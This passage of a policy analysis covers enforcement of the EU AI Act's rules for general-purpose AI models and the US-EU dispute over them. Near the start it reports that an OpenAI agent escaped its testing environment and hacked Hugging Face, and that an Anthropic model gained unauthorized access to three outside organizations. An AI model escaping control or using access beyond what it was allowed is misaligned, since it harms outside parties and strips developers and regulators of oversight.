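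Virkkunen told Euractiv that the security questions did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. This is roughly how Caroli and Uuk expected trust to work. Yet the two companies the Commission has pressed hardest in public, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the whole Code. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

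The Commission also took a harsher tone with providers. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could even recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

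It is uncertain how far the Act applies to such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape during testing, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say that its research exemption excludes testing. Sioli had told Caroli in 2025 that the EU does not regulate research and development. The Code, however, has duties that begin during a model's development, and CCIA had objected to those duties. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic made commitments about testing that the Act does not require of Meta. That would support Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the law. It would also give the AI Office a reason to value signatures, since the Code would cover a danger that the Act does not.

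Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups asked for full enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. That capacity was limited before enforcement began, when 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

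There is no public sign that Meta has faced closer scrutiny for refusing to sign. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the August requests, and Meta did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked. Its refusal may soon matter more, because in October it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and professional work. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the parameters that others need to run it. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) points out that even if Meta does, the Act's open-source exemption will not help a model with systemic risk. A model as capable as Meta describes would very likely fall into that category, and if Meta places it on the EU market, the company will have to meet Article 55 without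 the Code's checklist.

The Commission has not announced any fines under the GPAI rules, and it may have years to do so. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would set a five-year limit for imposing fines. Any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten.

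## What the rules mean for relations between the United States and the EU

The two companies the Commission has pressed hardest in public, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. In 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, few people expected it to lead to this. Allen interviewed Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Act's two rapporteurs, that year for CSIS's *The European Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Tudorache hoped to keep the Act close to the thinking of the EU's partners.

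He didn't expect the United States to pass a similar law. He thought the two sides could agree on values and on technical standards, so that their companies would build AI to similar specifications. But the legislation between values and standards "cannot converge", he said, because the two traditions of lawmaking differ. He also wanted Europeans to rethink the "Brussels effect", the tendency of other countries to copy EU rules. He thought the Act should also borrow from the EU's partners, for example by staying close to the definition of AI already used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies.

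### From regulating uses to regulating models

The 2022 draft sorted AI by its purpose, and Tudorache estimated that 80 to 90 percent of AI would not be regulated. Allen asked which companies behind an AI product would have to comply. Tudorache answered that a developer who only writes code for others to train is "regulation free", and that responsibility would fall on whoever trained the code on data and gave it a risky purpose.

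Allen tested this on an example in which one company makes generic computer vision software, a second adapts it to detect rust on machine parts, and a power plant uses the result. Tudorache agreed that the second company was in principle the right one to regulate, but he thought none of the three should be regulated in this case, because checking parts for rust does not affect the interests of individuals.

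The final Act still regulates AI systems by their use, but a provider of a GPAI model has duties as soon as it places the model on the EU market, whatever its customers do with it. Changes in the technology partly explain this difference. Tudorache was picturing code that did nothing until another company trained it. ChatGPT came out at the end of that year, and its developer had already trained the underlying model. By Tudorache's reasoning about data, some of the responsibility would have moved to the developer anyway.

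The change also concentrated part of the law on a few American companies. Rules on hiring software affect a great many businesses, many of them European, but the Code's drafters expected its strictest chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers at a time, according to *From Code to Compliance* (Prović 2025), a policy brief by an AI Office official and a think-tank researcher. The brief counted about 33 models above the compute threshold, which suggests that the rules could reach further than the drafters intended. Allen and his colleague Georgia Adamson noted in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (October 2024) that almost all the developers concerned were American.

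Tudorache had wanted central enforcement because 27 national regulators would interpret the same rules in different ways. The Act provides it for GPAI models, so American companies deal with one regulator, and the US government can raise its complaints with that regulator.

### The hope of common rules

In March 2024, Allen and Adamson had already proposed a way to bring the two sides together. The G7 had published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. Members of the European Parliament told CSIS that this was the best available starting point for the EU's Code, and they favored a "presumption of conformity" for companies that followed a more developed version of it. American companies could then have met the EU's requirements by following a text that their own government had helped write.

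The G7 code was not ready for that. Allen and Adamson conceded that its 11 principles were too vague for companies to put into practice. They proposed that the G7 take about eleven months, until February 2025, to turn the principles into tasks that someone could monitor, with the OECD providing the permanent staff that the G7 lacks. Japan's government funded the report, which recommended building on the work of Japan's G7 presidency. The report spells out GPAI as "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence", an international forum with the same initials as general-purpose AI.

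The EU wrote its own Code instead of using the G7's, which became the basis of a voluntary reporting scheme run by the OECD. But the substance of the two overlaps a good deal. Prović finds the same elements in the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the US government's risk management framework: a process for managing risk, model evaluations, cybersecurity and some outside scrutiny. Only the copyright measures in the EU's Code come specifically from European law. The differences are in how much detail the Code prescribes and in the fines that back up the Act.

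In the October 2024 report, Allen and Adamson placed their hopes in the new network of AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. It had ten members, including the United States and the EU, which the AI Office represented. They argued that shared definitions and test methods would lower trade barriers, since a company should not have to prove its product safe by ten measures in ten jurisdictions. They also appealed openly to U.S. interests, arguing that the network would help shape practices that "predominantly affect U.S. companies". The EU had not yet worked out the duties of developers of the most powerful models, and working with the AI Office in the network would give the United States some influence over those duties or, failing that, direct contact with the officials in charge.

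Microsoft funded the report and had an obvious interest in that influence. The US Department of Commerce, the network's first chair, used similar reasoning when it launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024. It said it wanted to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". By then the first draft of the Code had been published, and the administration that had built the network had two months left in office. The AI Office was the only member with a regulatory role, so the others could advise on its rules but had none of their own to offer in exchange.

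Caroli saw a more modest kind of convergence in the Code's second draft. Its security measures referred directly to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, and in her commentary for CSIS she took this as proof that the drafters cared about compatibility with other countries' approaches. Tudorache had predicted this sort of agreement on standards, though cybersecurity was an easy field in which to reach it. Caroli noted that cybersecurity is much more mature than AI safety, so the drafters could rely on established practice.

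### Washington's objections

Vice President JD Vance set the new administration's tone at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes him saying that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies". He warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In that account, his specific complaints were about the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which he saw as policing opinion.

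Later that month, in the White House's *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), President Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and other burdens on American companies. The threat covers any burden that is "discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to transfer significant funds or intellectual property" abroad. He also told officials to consider foreign regulations that could inhibit American companies' growth and to set up a process for businesses to report them.

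The memorandum deals mainly with taxes on digital services, and it also orders an investigation of European rules that affect free speech. It doesn't mention the AI Act, but Washington could easily consider a fine under the Act disproportionate, and companies have already complained that the Code threatens their trade secrets. Discrimination would be harder to show, because the compute threshold is the same for French, Chinese and American developers.

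In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the Code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025), the letter argued against adopting the Code in its current form. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* describes a demand to withdraw the Code and quotes the phrase "excessively burdensome". The mission also objected that parts of the Code were not in the Act, which was the industry group CCIA's main complaint. MLex's *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful* reported that a leading AI scientist advised the drafters to treat the letter as helpful suggestions. That advice makes more sense if Washington wanted the Code changed rather than dropped.

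The Commission said publicly that it would not back down. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly said the EU's digital rules were not negotiable in trade talks, and Prović took this as a promising sign that the EU could resist American pressure.

Some of the Act's negotiators were less confident. According to Fortune (2025), Brando Benifei and other lawmakers feared that the EU would weaken the rules under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March, they protested that the third draft had made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy. "This was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", they wrote, referring to the final negotiations on the Act. The US Mission's letter can't have caused that change, because it came a month later. Vance's speech came before the third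 draft, but so did months of lobbying by companies that wanted a shorter list of risks.

American companies did not follow their government's lead. In May 2025 an EU official told Kroet that they remained "very proactive" in the talks on the Code and that their attitude had not changed with the administration. Meta objected to the Code, but most of the leading American developers then signed it, which weakened any claim that it was unbearable for American business.

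### Simplification as a bargaining chip

CSIS published Caroli's questions and answers on the EU's AI industrial strategy, *The EU AI Continent Action Plan*, on 22 April 2025, in the middle of this dispute. She doubted that much of the plan was new. The Commission spoke of mobilizing €200 billion for AI, but private companies had pledged €150 billion of that, and by her count the Commission and the member states had so far committed only €7 billion. The plan's centerpiece was a set of "gigafactories", computing centers with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each.

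When the EU first set out to reduce its dependence on foreign chips in 2022, it was worried about a world shortage and Europe's reliance on Taiwan. In 2025, the same goal seemed to her to be aimed more at the United States, which she called an "increasingly unreliable" supplier. The Biden administration had contributed to this shift in its last weeks by issuing an export rule that restricted how roughly half of Europe could handle American chips.

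Many observers had expected the plan to propose a simpler AI Act. A leaked version included the phrase "opportunity to minimize the potential compliance burden", but the published one referred only to a "need to facilitate compliance". The Commission offered companies a help desk and opened a public consultation on simplification. Caroli suggested that it might have held back firmer proposals because Washington had made digital rules part of the tariff negotiations, and waiting would let the EU "keep all the possible cards in its hands".

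She offered this as one possible reading, and the evidence for it is thin. The wording could also have changed between the two drafts because the Commission had not yet decided what to simplify, and Caroli says in the same answer that it was still assessing how far to go. Later events fit her theory only loosely. The EU and the United States reached a trade deal in July 2025, and the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November. If simplification was a bargaining chip, the EU did not visibly use it to get the deal. The delay it eventually granted was for the high-risk rules, and European companies had asked for that too.

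### What the trade talks changed

The deal did not end the argument over technology. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) noted that the US Commerce Secretary had not ruled out further talks about what he called Europe's "attack on our tech companies". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) urged the US Trade Representative to treat the AI Act as a trade barrier. It estimated that the Act and several other EU laws each cost, or would cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. The estimate covers the whole Act, so it does not show how much the GPAI rules alone would cost.

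In May 2026 the Trade Representative's office welcomed the EU's progress on cutting its tariffs but said the EU still had to address regulatory matters, according to Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026). The European Parliament approved the deal in June by 440 votes to 151. *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) said it remained unclear whether the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms would survive American pressure. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported another threat, also in June, against countries planning new taxes on digital services.

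None of this changed the GPAI rules, and enforcement began on schedule in August 2026. On 14 August, Washington was again demanding changes to EU law, this time to environmental and human rights standards for supply chains (Euronews, *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*, 2026). Ten days later, the AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information. By late November, the dispute was about tariffs themselves, and the Commission was telling the United States to respect the agreed ceiling of 15 percent (Gaveas, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, 2026).

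So Virkkunen's position held, at least for these rules. It may not have been tested hard, since Washington's most public threats were about taxes, platforms and supply chains. A large fine for an American developer would test it more, because fines are among the burdens Trump promised to answer with tariffs.

### The Code's influence outside Europe

Caroli thought a successful Code was "likely to set the standard for future AI safety rules worldwide". Chatham House also expected it to have a global impact, partly because most of the companies that complained about it had still signed it, though it acknowledged that the extent of Europe's influence on AI rules is hotly debated. Prović gives a more modest account, in which the Code mainly gives legal weight to norms that governments and companies had already accepted and does less to export new European rules.

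Many people in the United States worried about such influence. Miller (2025) reported Caroli's answer to Republicans who feared that states were importing the Act, in *Concerns over 'Americanized' versions of EU AI law overblown, EU's Caroli says*. She said that bills in Virginia and Connecticut resembled it only superficially. Those bills dealt with high-risk uses of AI, such as decisions about jobs and loans, so her reassurance did not extend to laws on the models themselves.

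California passed a law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. It has much in common with the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Large developers must write a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The law's threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the EU's. Developers must publish their frameworks, with redactions where necessary, while the Code requires them to publish only summaries.

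Both the Code and the California law build on safety frameworks that the leading companies had already written, so the resemblance does not prove that California copied Europe. But Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the Code's transparency chapter, was also a lead writer of the expert report that informed the California law. The Trump administration has opposed state rules as well as European ones. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which suggests that the administration's objections to the Code were not only about foreigners regulating American companies.

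The network of safety institutes also survived the change of government, though in altered form. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mission, as Prović quotes it, now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". Allen and Adamson had wanted an American institute to work with the AI Office and help shape its rules, but the new center has instructions to resist them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain coordinating.
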